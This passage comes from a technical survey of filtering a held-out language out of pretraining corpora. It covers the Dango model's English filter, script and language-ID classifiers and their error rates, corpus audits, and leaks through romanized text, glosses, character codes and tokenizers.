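Dropping the whole document is the safest option, but it also removes the most unrelated text, since a long English article about Japan may be lost because of two Japanese characters. For a language like Georgian, the loss in volume is probably small because few English pages contain Georgian letters. The loss in subject matter is more serious because those pages are mostly about Georgia. Removing them leaves a model with less training text about the country as well as the language, and either gap may make it fail a question about Tbilisi. An evaluator comparing it with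 a second model can correct for this by dropping the mixed pages from both corpora and adding only the pages entirely in Georgian to the second model's corpus, so that both models are trained on the same English text about Georgia.

### Dango: removing English from a Japanese corpus

Matta, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced a harder version of this problem in *Dango*, which describes a Japanese language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They wanted the model to imitate a Japanese speaker starting to learn English, so it had to learn Japanese first with as little English as possible. They started from the Japanese part of an existing corpus, mostly web pages and PDF files from the web archive of Japan's National Diet Library, and found a substantial amount of English in it. They could not remove all Latin letters, because ordinary Japanese text is full of words like "ok" and "Excel". They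 decided to keep short fragments of this kind and remove anything longer, so Dango was deliberately exposed to some English.

Their program applies three filters in turn:

| Filter | Removes a line with | Drops a document with |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed characters | (works on whole documents only) | more than 1% or 0.1% of characters not on the list |
| English | more than 20 Latin letters, more than four Latin words in a row, or too high a proportion of Latin letters | more than 5% of its lines removed |
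| Chinese | any character on a blocklist | more than 0.1% of its lines removed |

The list of allowed characters consists of the two Japanese syllabaries (hiragana and katakana), Han characters, punctuation, emoji, and ASCII, which includes the unaccented Latin letters and the digits. Cyrillic, Arabic and the Korean alphabet are not on it. Matta and colleagues give the threshold as 1% in the main text of their paper but as 0.1% in the appendix, both in the description and in the list of settings. The difference affects even ordinary Japanese pages. The popular emoticon (゚Д゚) uses a Cyrillic letter as its mouth, so a forum page of 1,500 characters that contains it twice is 0.13% Cyrillic. The filter would keep that page at 1% and remove it at 0.1%.

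The English filter skips lines with fewer than eight Latin letters, which the team considered harmless. They describe its rule on proportions in three different ways:

- In the main text, the filter removes a line if the ratio of Japanese to English characters is below 40%. Latin letters then make up more than about 71% of the two together.
- In the appendix's description, it removes a line if the ratio of Latin to non-Latin characters is above 40%, so that Latin letters make up more than about 29% of the line.
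- In the list of settings, it removes a line if Latin letters are more than 40% of all characters.

The filter removes any line with more than 20 Latin letters, so the wording of the rule matters only for lines with 8 to 20. To pass the filter, a line with 12 Latin letters needs at least 17 characters in total under the main text's version, 30 under the list of settings, and 42 under the appendix's description. Only the program can show which version the team ran.

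Two invented lines show how the rules work:

漁師は雨の前に三つの網を直した。The fisherman repaired three nets before the rain.

「網」は英語でfishing netです。 ("網 is 'fishing net' in English.")

The filter removes the line about the fisherman because its 42 Latin letters and eight English words in a row break both limits. The line about the fishing net has ten Latin letters in two words, so only the proportion matters. Those letters make up 48% of its 21 characters, which is too many under either version in the appendix. Under the main text's version, the line stays because its ratio of Japanese to Latin characters is seven to ten, or 70%.

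If the line gave the translation as just "net", it would have three Latin letters and no version of the filter would flag it. The rules therefore miss translations of single short words. One of the removed documents that Matta and colleagues print is a vocabulary list with entries such as 門もん gate. That entry has only four Latin letters and would pass by itself, but the document was removed because enough of the longer entries broke the rules. A list made up entirely of short words would have stayed in the corpus.

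The document rules are stricter than they look. In a document of 19 lines or fewer, a single removed line is more than 5%, so one English sentence is enough to remove a short web page. The Chinese filter matches characters that Chinese uses and Japanese does not, mainly simplified forms. A typical example would be 这 ("this"). At the filter's 0.1% threshold, one such character is enough to drop any document of fewer than 1,000 lines. Chinese text that contains only characters shared with Japanese would still pass.

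Filtering reduced the corpus from 592 billion to 376 billion tokens, a loss of 36%, and from about 476 million documents to 336 million. The losses varied a lot by source. In this table, the percentages are shares of documents, and the separate figures sometimes add up to slightly more than the total:

| Source | Allowed characters | English | Chinese | Total dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 6.89% | 23.00% | 0.17% | 29.96% |
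| Kaken (research projects) | 13.13% | 54.67% | 0.00% | 67.80% |
| Library archive, web pages | 2.61% | 13.03% | 0.07% | 15.70% |
| Library archive, PDFs | 14.10% | 8.61% | 0.18% | 22.84% |
| Wikipedia | 7.35% | 23.82% | 0.22% | 31.32% |
| All sources | 7.67% | 21.65% | 0.17% | 29.39% |

Kaken, a database of publicly funded research in Japan, lost two thirds of its records, presumably because many of them also give a title or summary in English. The filter therefore changed the corpus's subject matter as well as its languages. The PDFs are the only source that lost more documents to the character list than to the English filter, perhaps because text extraction from PDFs often produces garbled characters.

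These losses still left the team with enough data, since they trained Dango on only 100 billion of the remaining tokens. They compared it with two models of the same size and design: one trained on the unfiltered Japanese corpus, and llm-jp-3, whose training text was roughly half English. Dango lost little ability in Japanese. It scored 0.029 below llm-jp-3 on a broad set of Japanese tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and all three models scored about the same on Japanese minimal pairs.

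On English minimal pairs, the unfiltered twin scored 0.917, although its training corpus was supposed to be Japanese, while Dango stayed near 0.65 even after 100 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the filter removed most of what teaches a model English grammar, but not all of it, since Dango still scored above chance (0.5). A likely reason is that the filter allows short phrases. The English pairs test subject-verb agreement, and a four-word phrase is long enough to show that "you" goes with "are". Dango's tokenizer, from llm-jp-3, also has ready-made tokens for many English words. In Russian and Chinese, all three models did poorly and Dango did worst, so there was little for the other two filters to prevent.

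Dango could hardly write English at this stage. After some training in following Japanese instructions, which included a few translation examples, it translated a sentence that means "I went to a cafe where there were cute dogs" as "I am beautiful dog." We can't tell whether it had picked up the word "dog" from those examples or from the filtered corpus.

The value of the filtering depends on the mistakes the models made after the team taught them English with short lessons in Japanese. The team compared these with mistakes in essays by Japanese learners, using a measure that is 0 when errors are spread in the same way over seven features, such as tense and agreement. Dango scored 0.0110 and the unfiltered twin 0.0304, so Dango's pattern of errors was clearly more like the learners'. On a measure that also includes how often the errors occur, the two were almost equal, at 0.247 and 0.250.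 Dango's pattern was even closer to that of Korean learners, at 0.0094 on the first measure, which Matta and colleagues explain by the similarity between Korean and Japanese.

### Keeping only Latin letters

The reverse, removing all non-Latin letters from an English corpus, should be easier because English prose rarely needs them. Requiring every letter in a document to be Latin would exclude Georgian, Thai, Arabic and Japanese scripts at once, but not romanized text or languages written in Latin script, such as French.

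Several teams have cleaned a corpus by keeping only Latin-script text. The training text for *RoQLlama* (2024), a Romanian model, contained a lot of mislabelled text in Slavic languages, and its developers eliminated most of that text by removing every sentence with a non-Latin letter. *Evaluation of HTR models without Ground Truth Material* (2022) describes a Latin-language web corpus filtered to keep only lines made up of Latin letters, numbers and some punctuation marks. The corpus shrank from 390 million to about 206 million tokens, but this includes the removal of duplicates and dummy text, so how much the script rule alone removed is unknown.

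*gaBERT* (Barry, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) gives a better idea of the losses. The researchers first applied basic clean-up rules to Irish text for a language model, which left 9.0 million sentences with 170.8 million words. When they also required every letter to be Latin and two language classifiers to be confident about the language, 7.7 million sentences with 161.2 million words remained. The stricter rules removed 14% of the sentences but only 6% of the words, because the removed sentences averaged about seven words, compared with 19 across the full set. A grammatical parser built on the resulting model worked about as well as with the basic rules alone.

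*LAMB* has a much looser rule, which shows why thresholds meant for cleaning data shouldn't be reused to exclude a language. It discards a sample if Latin letters make up less than 70% of the non-space characters, or if there are more than half as many non-Latin letters as Latin ones. The second test has no effect, because a sample that passes the first has at most 30% non-Latin letters, which is less than half of 70%. The Tokyo line passes easily, with 29 Latin letters out of 34 characters, and a sample could pass with more than a quarter of its characters in Georgian.

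A strict rule, on the other hand, discards a lot of good text just because it contains a name in another script. *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (2020) describes collecting Wikipedia sentences in South Asian scripts and notes that fluent text in these languages sometimes gives the name of a person or place in Latin letters in brackets. English text likewise sometimes gives a foreign name in its original script in brackets.

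No published model seems to have been trained on English text free of all other scripts in order to test a held-out language. Researchers have found other ways to get models trained on little or no foreign text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used existing single-language models and checked samples of their training text with a language classifier. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a model on computer-generated sequences that contained no human language.

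In the closest case, *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) held out arithmetic to test whether a model that had never seen the number zero could work out how to use it. They trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's corpus, after removing numbers and mathematical symbols. They dropped texts that a classifier could not confidently identify as English, then any text containing a character that does not belong to natural language, such as + or =. Simple versions of this filter would have left only a small fraction of the corpus, so before filtering they rewrote numbers below a million as words ("100%" became "one hundred percent"), and they exempted common date and time formats. Even so, only 45.1% of the documents remained.

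They also trained a second model on an unfiltered part of the corpus, equal in size to the filtered one. It was far better than the filtered model at predicting arithmetic problems, which suggests that the filter worked. Matching the sizes is also useful in a language test, because otherwise the filtered model might do worse only because it was trained on less text.

A filter for foreign scripts should remove far fewer documents than this one, because digits and mathematical symbols are shared characters and would not count against a document. It could also use the idea of rewriting harmless characters before counting, for example by replacing a lone β with "beta". Zeng and colleagues may already have produced a suitable model. They describe their aim as text that is entirely natural language and specifically English, but they don't say whether a Georgian or Han name was enough to exclude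 an English article. If it was, researchers could also use their model to test languages in other scripts.

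## Filtering by language when the alphabet is shared

A filter that keeps only Latin letters leaves all the French in an English corpus. To find it, a developer needs language identification. The usual tool is a small classifier built with fastText, a program that Joulin, Grave and colleagues presented in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016). The classifier is fast enough to label a whole pretraining corpus, but in a corpus that large, even a very low error rate means a lot of mislabeled text.

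### How a classifier picks a language

Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023), in *GlotLID*, trained a fastText classifier on 1,832 languages, and their settings are typical. The program splits a text into words and into overlapping runs of two to five characters, so that *filets*, the French for "nets", yields "fi", "il", "file", "lets" and so on. During training, each run and each common word acquires a list of 256 numbers. To classify a text, the program averages these lists over the whole text and computes a score z for every language, which is a weighted sum of the 256 averages. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

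p(French) = e^z(French) / (e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(n)),

where the sum covers all n languages that the classifier knows.

Since these probabilities add up to 1, text in an unknown language still gets a known language as its most likely label. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) found that most of the web text its classifier labelled as Uyghur was really Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script. The classifier had learned those two languages only in Cyrillic. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "trash bin" languages for those that collect many kinds of mislabelled text this way, and gives the example of Ligurian, a regional language of Italy. The OpenLID-v3 classifier has an extra label for text that is not in any language.

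A confidence threshold deals with some of these cases. If the highest probability is below the threshold, the program labels the text "undetermined". Undetermined text stays in the corpus if the filter only removes documents labelled French with a probability of at least 0.5, but not if it keeps only documents labelled English with a probability of at least 0.65. The English web corpus FineWeb uses the second rule, and *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of web documents pass. An evaluator holding out French could go further and remove any text with a French probability above, say, 5%, even if English is the top label.

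No threshold makes whole-document labels safe, because the probability is not the proportion of the document that is in English. The program averages over the document before it computes the scores, so the logarithm of the odds of English against French is also an average over the document's parts, weighted by length. Suppose the classifier gives log odds of 10 in favour of English for the English part of a page (about 22,000 to 1) and 10 in favour of French for the French part. If the page is 10% French, the result is

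0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8,

or odds of about 3,000 to 1, which is a 99.97% probability of English. A page that is 40% French still gets 88%. Under these assumptions, a threshold of 0.65 would keep a page that was up to 47% French, and a threshold of 0.99 would keep one that was up to 27% French. This is how the French quotations in GPT-2's training data could have survived a filter that was working as designed.

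Labelling each line or sentence catches most whole sentences in French, but short texts give the classifier less evidence. Fedorova and colleagues found that errors often came from dates, foreign words and personal names that could occur in any language. A single French word in an English sentence usually still gets through. As with a script filter, it is safest to drop the whole page if any line is French. An entropy score, which measures how mixed a page's labels are, can help find such pages.

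### What small error rates add up to

A filter's recall is the proportion of the foreign text that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the proportion of the other text that it wrongly flags.

Take a corpus of a trillion tokens, of which 2% are not English, and a filter with 99% recall. The filter misses

1,000,000,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 200,000,000 tokens.

A filter with 99% recall would miss 200 million of the 20 billion tokens it should remove. That is about as much text as all the Bengali in PaLM's training data, though spread over many languages. To miss only a million tokens, the filter would need a recall of 99.995%. Adding a second classifier of the same design, trained on similar data, gives a limited improvement because both tend to fail on the same short, garbled or mixed lines. If their mistakes were independent, they would together miss only 1% of 1%, or two million tokens.

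False positives matter in a different way. Suppose that a billion documents include 1,000 in a rare language, and that the classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It wrongly flags about 100,000 documents. Caswell and colleagues give a formula for the precision of the flagged set, meaning the proportion of it that really is in the language:

precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f),

where x is the language's share of all documents, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. With a recall of 99%, the classifier finds 990 of the 1,000 documents, and the precision is 990 / 100,990, or just under 1%.

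The 100,000 false positives are a serious problem for someone who wants to train a model on the rare language, but they matter little to someone who wants to keep it out, because discarding them removes only 0.01% of the corpus. Even a false-positive rate of 1% would remove only 1% of the documents. An exclusion filter should therefore favour recall, whereas most published classifiers and thresholds are meant for building corpora and favour precision.

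But the documents lost to false positives are not a random sample. Half of the text that Caswell and colleagues' classifier labelled as Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, consisted of English sentences that contained the word "essay" at least three times. Letter sequences such as "essa" and "ess" are very common in Oromo. Excluding Oromo with that classifier would have removed many English pages advertising essays, which would probably have done little harm. Excluding French might remove English pages full of French names. As with Georgian, the evaluator should then remove the same pages from the comparison model's corpus.

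### An audit of six English corpora

Blevins and Zettlemoyer were the first to measure how much foreign text remains in the corpora used to train well-known English models, and whether it affects those models. They ran a fastText classifier line by line on six corpora and counted a line as non-English if the classifier's confidence was above 0.6. For C4, the largest corpus, they classified only the first 50 million documents, about 14%, and projected the total from those. The C4 share in this table is the one they report, and the other shares are calculated from their token counts.

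| Corpus | Non-English tokens | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 322,000 | 0.04% |
| Stories | 682,000 | 0.01% |
| English Wikipedia | 983,000 | 0.05% |
| OpenWebText | 18.6 million | 0.3% |
| CC-News | 201 million | 1.5% |
| C4 | 406 million | 0.22% |

C4 has the most foreign text even though its makers had used a classifier to remove non-English pages. OpenWebText contains about 2.5 million tokens of French, which is roughly consistent with the 10 megabytes the GPT-2 team found in their own corpus.

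Blevins and Zettlemoyer then read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus. In OpenWebText, 175 were entirely foreign, four mixed English with another language, two contained a text and its translation, and one was English with a foreign name. The other 18 were flagged by mistake, with 12 in plain English and six containing no language. The classifier did worse on Stories, where 55 of the 200 lines were plain English and 22 contained no language, so the count for that corpus is too high. Many of the English lines were short or in non-standard spelling, such as "circlin' ova dem trees".

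This check measures only precision. Nobody read the lines that the classifier labelled as English, so French words and phrases in them were not counted, and the totals for the web corpora may well be too low.

The second half of the study compared three English models, BERT, RoBERTa and T5. BERT's training data contained about 1.3 million non-English tokens and RoBERTa's contained 222 million, while T5 was trained on C4. In one task, the models predicted hidden words in non-English text. In another, Blevins and Zettlemoyer trained a simple classifier to label parts of speech in each language, using only the model's internal representation of the sentence.

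For the larger version of RoBERTa, the rank correlation between the amount of a language in the training data and performance in that language was 0.67 for labelling parts of speech and 0.69 for predicting hidden words, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Individual languages fit the pattern. The smaller RoBERTa had 10.1 million tokens of French in its training data, and labelling French parts of speech from its representations was 93.7% accurate, compared with 89.6% for giving each word its most common label. In Basque, with only 7,000 tokens, accuracy was 72.7%, below the 77.6% from the most-common-label method.

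The correlation for parts of speech was weaker for the other models, at 0.31 to 0.34 for BERT and only 0.13 for T5. Blevins and Zettlemoyer attribute this to tokenizers that replace many non-Latin characters with a placeholder, and when they controlled for languages in other scripts, the figure for T5 rose to 0.31. They also tested whether grammatical similarity to English was a better explanation than exposure. It was clearly weaker for RoBERTa but about equally strong for BERT. The case for exposure therefore depends mostly on RoBERTa.

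This evidence is also only correlational. The languages with the most text in an English web corpus are mainly European ones that share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary with English, and any of the three could help a model. Blevins and Zettlemoyer point out that retraining the models on text verified to be English would settle the matter, but they did not do it. Matta and colleagues later made that kind of comparison for English in a Japanese corpus. Their results show that a model can learn a good deal of a language's grammar from stray text, at least when there is as much of it as in that corpus.

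Exposure to a second language may not fully explain transfer between languages. The audit in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* found at most 0.1% English in the non-English corpora used to train its main single-language models. The researchers used translated sentences to find a rotation that maps the English model's internal states onto the German model's. They then rotated the English model's internal state for a fact and inserted it into the German model. In 85% of cases, the German model's answer changed to match. So the two models had organised facts in similar ways with almost no exposure to each other's language. The researchers had to supply the rotation, so this doesn't mean the German model could read English. But it may help explain why a small amount of foreign text can produce a lot of transfer, since the model may only have to connect two structures that are already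 alike.

Keeping a single held-out language out of training data is more feasible than Blevins and Zettlemoyer suggest. They conclude that controlling which languages a model is trained on is "nearly impossible", because classifiers make mistakes and nobody can filter a web corpus by hand. They are right if the goal is to remove all foreign text from a web-scale corpus, but an evaluator has to remove only one language and perhaps its relatives. The filters behind their six corpora were also meant to produce usable English text, and missing some foreign text did no harm to that purpose. Their audit shows what ordinary cleaning leaves behind, and a filter that discarded a few percent of the English could leave much less.

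Even a small percentage of English can be a lot of text in a large corpus. The single-language corpora in the 2026 experiments were at most about a gigabyte each, so 0.1% English was no more than about a megabyte. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.1% would be a billion tokens.

### How accurate classifiers are now

A language classifier's published accuracy depends heavily on the test text. Most tests report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). GlotLID scores 96.5 out of 100 on FLORES+, a set of professionally translated sentences in more than 200 languages. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested it in *CommonLID* on 373,230 lines of ordinary web text in 109 languages, which more than eighty volunteers helped label, and it scored 68.6 on the languages it covers. OpenLID-v2's score fell from 90.4 to 68.0, and that of CLD2, an older classifier that covers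 fewer languages, fell from 87.8 to 79.3. The two tests include different languages, so the drops are not purely due to messier text.

Even these web results may overstate how well the classifiers perform. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues could not ask volunteers to search random web pages for rare languages, so they mostly used existing classifiers to choose the pages. Text that every classifier had missed had little chance of getting into the test, and filtering would leave that same text in the corpus.

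Large language models are not an obvious replacement. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored lower than GlotLID on both 76 widely supported languages (91.8 against 93.5) and African languages (66.6 against 90.6). Newer models may do better, but running one over a trillion tokens would cost far more than running fastText.

False-positive rates look tiny because they are averages over many languages. *What Language is This?* (2026) reports a rate of 0.00202% for its new classifier, UniLID, and 0.00271% for fastText trained on the same data. On a billion documents, the fastText rate means about 27,000 false positives for an average language. Across some 1,940 languages, that adds up to roughly 5% of all documents being mislabeled. Evaluating a particular exclusion requires a more specific figure, such as how often the classifier labels English text as French.

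Closely related languages are much harder to tell apart. Fedorova and colleagues tested OpenLID-v3 on several groups of them, and recall varied greatly with the language and the kind of text. For the Scandinavian languages, the first column below shows recall on FLORES+ and the second on noisy Wikipedia sentences. For the others, the first column shows recall on parliamentary debates and the second on Twitter, where the test covered only about 120 users.

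| Language | Recall, more formal text | Recall, noisier text |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 99.9% | 93.3% |
| Danish | 99.2% | 93.6% |
| Norwegian Bokmål | 96.8% | 83.2% |
| Croatian | 79.2% | 54.5% |
| Bosnian | 47.7% | 76.2% |
| Serbian in Latin script | 53.8% | 30.9% |

The previous version of the classifier had no label for Serbian in Latin script. Annotators checked the Bosnian part of a web corpus built with that version and found that half of the text was Serbian.

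Many of these errors are harmless if the aim is an English-only corpus, since a filter that mistakes Serbian for Bosnian still removes the text. They are serious if an evaluator wants to hold out Serbian but keep Bosnian and Croatian. At the recall in the table, almost half of the Serbian parliamentary text and more than two thirds of the Serbian tweets would stay in the training data. Removing the whole group would be better even with a perfect filter, because a model trained on Croatian would learn most of Serbian.

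Corpus builders increasingly combine classifiers. Fedorova and colleagues, for example, accept a label only if OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID agree on it, which lowers the false-positive rate. On the Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian tweets the two never agreed, so requiring agreement would have found none of the text. An evaluator who wants to exclude a language should instead remove a text if either classifier flags it.

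Thresholds from corpus building need the same caution. For FineWeb2, a web corpus in more than 1,000 languages, Penedo and colleagues set each language's threshold at the median confidence for its documents minus one standard deviation, limited to the range 0.3 to 0.9. They chose this rule because it selected good training text. A document below the French threshold may still be French, and an evaluator trying to keep French out of the training data would want to remove it.

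Filtering by language still works worst for rare languages. Penedo and colleagues report that false positives sometimes make up more than 90% of a rare language's corpus when the language is related to a widely used one. They therefore compiled lists of words that are common in one language and uncommon in others. In roughly a third of about 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the listed words, and for these languages they removed most such documents. An evaluator can use the same kind of list to improve recall, by removing every line that contains a few of the held-out language's typical words, whatever the classifier's label. For French, this would remove a line containing both *avec* and *nous*, even in the middle of an English page.

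## How a language gets past a script filter

A strict script filter removes every Georgian letter from a corpus, but it leaves Georgian written in other characters and English pages that explain Georgian. It also doesn't affect text that developers add after it runs. Researchers have measured some of these leaks, but for others there are only examples.

### Romanized text

Georgian can be written in Latin letters, as in *Gamarjoba, rogora khar?* ("Hello, how are you?"). A filter that deletes Georgian letters keeps this line, and so does one that accepts only Latin letters. In Arabizi, the informal Latin spelling of Arabic, people also use digits as letters, as in *7abibi* ("my dear"), where 7 stands for ح.

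In private messages, romanization can be more common than the native script. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) sampled WhatsApp messages to a maternal health organisation in India. Of 860 Hindi messages, 702 (82%) were in Latin letters, as were 73% of Telugu messages and 39% of Marathi messages. One sender asked what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy: "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye".

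Few private messages end up in a web corpus, so the share there is lower. Benton, Gutkin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification*, counted the romanized sentences in a large web corpus that exists in two versions, before and after cleaning. Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023), in *MADLAD-400*, who built the corpus, give the native-script counts. Together they yield these figures, in which each share is a percentage of all the language's sentences:

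| Language | Romanized, before cleaning | Share | Romanized, after cleaning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 22.6 million | 8.2% | 1.2 million | 0.8% |
| Telugu | 4.4 million | 6.9% | 269,000 | 0.6% |
| Malayalam | 3.5 million | 4.5% | 77,000 | 0.1% |
| Tamil | 3.4 million | 2.7% | 143,000 | 0.2% |

Cleaning removed about 95% of the romanized Hindi but only 40% of the Hindi in its own script. Some of the removed text was probably not Hindi. One rule also penalizes a document for each sentence whose language label differs from the document's, and irregular spelling makes such mismatches likely. Still, 1.2 million sentences of romanized Hindi remained, or about 18 million words at 15 words a sentence. There seems to be no similar count for romanized Georgian, for pinyin (the standard romanization of Chinese), or for song lyrics and names.

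A model can learn most of a language from text written in Latin letters. Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026), in *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, trained small models on the same documents either in the original script or romanized, and averaged their scores on five tasks, such as identifying a text's topic. For Arabic, Hindi and Russian, the scores differed by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Romanization lowered the score from 78.4 to 74.1 for Chinese and by about three points for Japanese. A more precise romanization, which keeps more accents, recovered at least half of each loss.

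Chinese loses more in romanization because many of its words sound alike. In pinyin, *quán lì* can mean "with full effort", "rights" or "power", which are written with different Chinese characters. Zheng and Zhou (2026), in *What If Chinese Were Latinized?*, trained models on Chinese Wikipedia in pinyin with tone marks. These models scored 61% to 62% on Chinese minimal pairs, compared with 68.4% for models trained on characters and 50% for guessing. The pinyin models did almost as well as the character models on word order, but much worse where the grammatical difference depends on particular characters. So someone who removed all Han characters but left a large amount of pinyin could not claim that the model knew no Chinese grammar.

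A specialised corpus can consist entirely of romanized text. *One Model is All You Need* (2024) describes ByT5-Sanskrit, a model trained on about 5.4 billion characters of Sanskrit in Latin transliteration. A filter for Devanagari, the usual script for Sanskrit today, would have removed none of it.

However, all these models were also tested in Latin letters, and it is much less clear how well romanized text prepares a model for a test in the native script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) searched existing models for internal units that respond mainly to one language, running separate searches with native-script and romanized versions of the same sentences. Typically, less than 30% of the units found were common to both versions, although the larger models could translate romanized text well. Those models had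 probably trained on both scripts. A model that knew only romanized Georgian would first have to match Georgian letters to Latin ones, and no one seems to have tested whether it could. The risk is therefore greatest for tests in transliteration, like the Manchu test, and for prompts that explain the alphabet.

To find romanized text, a developer needs a classifier trained on it. Ordinary training is not enough, because people spell the same word in different ways. Benton and colleagues list *sampoorn*, *samporan*, *sampuran* and *sumpoorn* for one Hindi word meaning "complete". In earlier tests on South Asian languages, the best classifiers were almost 99% accurate on native scripts but just over 80% accurate on romanized text, where a fastText classifier reached only 71.5%. Benton and colleagues used a program to romanize native-script training text, picking at random among likely spellings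 of each word. This raised a simple linear classifier's F1 from 74.7% to 85.4%, and adding romanized text from the web raised it to 88.2%.

An evaluator could do the same with the Georgian text that the script filter removed. This would require examples of how people romanize Georgian, and the classifier would wrongly flag some English. We don't know how much, because Benton and colleagues' test contained only South Asian languages. Word lists are riskier here than for French. In romanized Hindi, *main* means "I" and *the* means "were", so a careless Hindi list would remove most of the English corpus. It is best to keep pages that contain Georgian names, since removing every page that mentions Tbilisi would remove most of what the model could learn about Georgia.

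### Writing about the language

Linguists usually print examples with a gloss, a translation of each part of each word. A Georgian example in an English-language grammar might look like this:

| k'ac-i | c'er-s | c'eril-s |
|---|---|---|
| man-NOM | write-3SG | letter-DAT |

"The man writes a letter."

The labels mean nominative, third person singular and dative. A model can learn three words and three endings from this one line, even though it contains no Georgian letters. Textbooks, phrasebooks and dictionaries that transliterate Georgian provide similar material. An English sentence such as "Georgian has no grammatical gender" could also help a model answer a question about Georgian grammar, although it isn't language exposure because it contains no Georgian text.

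Nobody seems to have counted such material in any pretraining corpus, but some evidence shows how much it can teach. The Kalamang experiments suggest that example sentences and word lists help a model translate far more than explanations do. Matta and colleagues used 8,938 short lessons to teach English to Dango, their Japanese model. Each lesson explained one English word in Japanese, gave an example sentence with its translation, and commented on usage. Dango scored 31.7 BLEU when translating beginner-level sentences into English after training on only the beginners' lessons, and 21.6 on the most advanced sentences after training on all the lessons.

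This probably overstates the effect the same lessons would have in a pretraining corpus. Dango had already learned some English phrases, the test sentences came from lessons written the same way, and a model learns more from concentrated lessons at the end of training than from the same text scattered among billions of other documents. But 8,938 entries is no more than a modest dictionary contains.

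A developer can find pages to remove by searching for the language's name near words like "suffix", "verb" or "pronunciation", or for gloss labels such as 3SG. Searching for the name alone would also remove property listings for Georgian houses in England. Even the narrower search will remove general linguistics pages that quote one Georgian example among many, and it will miss a phrasebook that names the language only in its title. These errors are worth accepting for a test of learning from a grammar book. They matter less for a test of transfer, although any glossed examples left in would still weaken a claim that the training data contained none of the language.

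### Characters stored as codes

Computers often store a character as a sequence of plain ASCII letters, digits and punctuation marks. The Russian word мир means "peace" or "world". Its first letter, м, has the code point U+043C, and each of the following forms represents it:

| Form | м | мир | Typical place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent-encoding | `%D0%BC` | `%D0%BC%D0%B8%D1%80` | Web addresses |
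| Backslash escape | `\u043c` | `\u043c\u0438\u0440` | Program code and data files |
| HTML reference | `&#1084;` | `&#1084;&#1080;&#1088;` | Source code of web pages |

UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, stores м as the two bytes D0 and BC. The HTML form uses the code point in decimal, which is 1084 (4 × 256 + 3 × 16 + 12).

A script filter that runs on the undecoded text finds no Cyrillic. The only letters in `%D0%BC` are D, B and C, so the filter counts the string as entirely Latin. If a later step in the pipeline converts the codes, the Cyrillic letters reappear after the check. Decoding must therefore come before filtering. A model could also learn from codes that are never converted. For example, a program's translation file may contain an English message followed by its Georgian version in backslash escapes, and the model could learn the escapes as a kind of spelling.

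Some text needs decoding more than once. For example, `&amp;#1084;` becomes `&#1084;` after one pass and м after two, so the program should repeat the step until nothing changes. Decoding takes little computing time, but it can damage text about programming, where the codes are the subject. As with NFKC, the developer can decode a copy, run the filter on that, and train on the original. Nobody seems to have measured how much foreign text survives in these codes.

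Old fonts cause a harder problem. Before Unicode was widespread, people often typed ASCII characters in a font that displayed them as other characters. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) gives the example `172is4wo`, which such a font displays as a word in Ewe, a West African language. Decoding can't help, because the stored text is `172is4wo`. The paper suggests that a large amount of text in some languages may be hidden in such fonts, but does not measure it.

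Caswell and colleagues mention Kruti Dev, a font of this kind for Devanagari, which needs a separate detector and converter. Anyone holding out Hindi would have to add one for Kruti Dev and one for each other such font in use. Zawgyi, an old encoding for Burmese, is less of a threat to a script filter because it uses code points from the Burmese range, so a filter for those characters removes the text. Zawgyi text displays incorrectly when software treats it as standard Unicode, so Kudugunta and colleagues converted the documents that were probably in Zawgyi.

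### The tokenizer

A developer who reuses a multilingual model's tokenizer also reuses its vocabulary, which may have been built on text in the held-out language. The Georgian greeting გამარჯობა has nine letters and takes up 27 bytes. A byte-based tokenizer with no Georgian in its vocabulary may split the word into as many as 27 tokens, while one built partly on Georgian might need only two or three.

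*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a tokenizer designed for Indian languages uses 2.3 tokens per word for Tamil in its own script and 6.0 for the same text converted to Latin letters. For Bengali, the figures are 2.1 and 3.4. Since only the script changes, the gap reflects how well the tokenizer's vocabulary fits each way of writing.

The ready-made pieces show the model which sequences of letters are common in the language and sometimes where an ending begins, but they don't include meanings. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. In a new model these numbers start out random, and they become useful only through training on text that contains the token.

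Matta and colleagues make this distinction about Dango. They acknowledge that its 99,584-token vocabulary was not built from Japanese alone, since it also covers English, but they point out that the model learned all its embeddings from scratch. If a filter removed every trace of Georgian, the embeddings of Georgian tokens would still carry no meaning at test time. This might even put the model at a disadvantage to one that reads Georgian byte by byte, which has at least trained on many of those bytes in other scripts.

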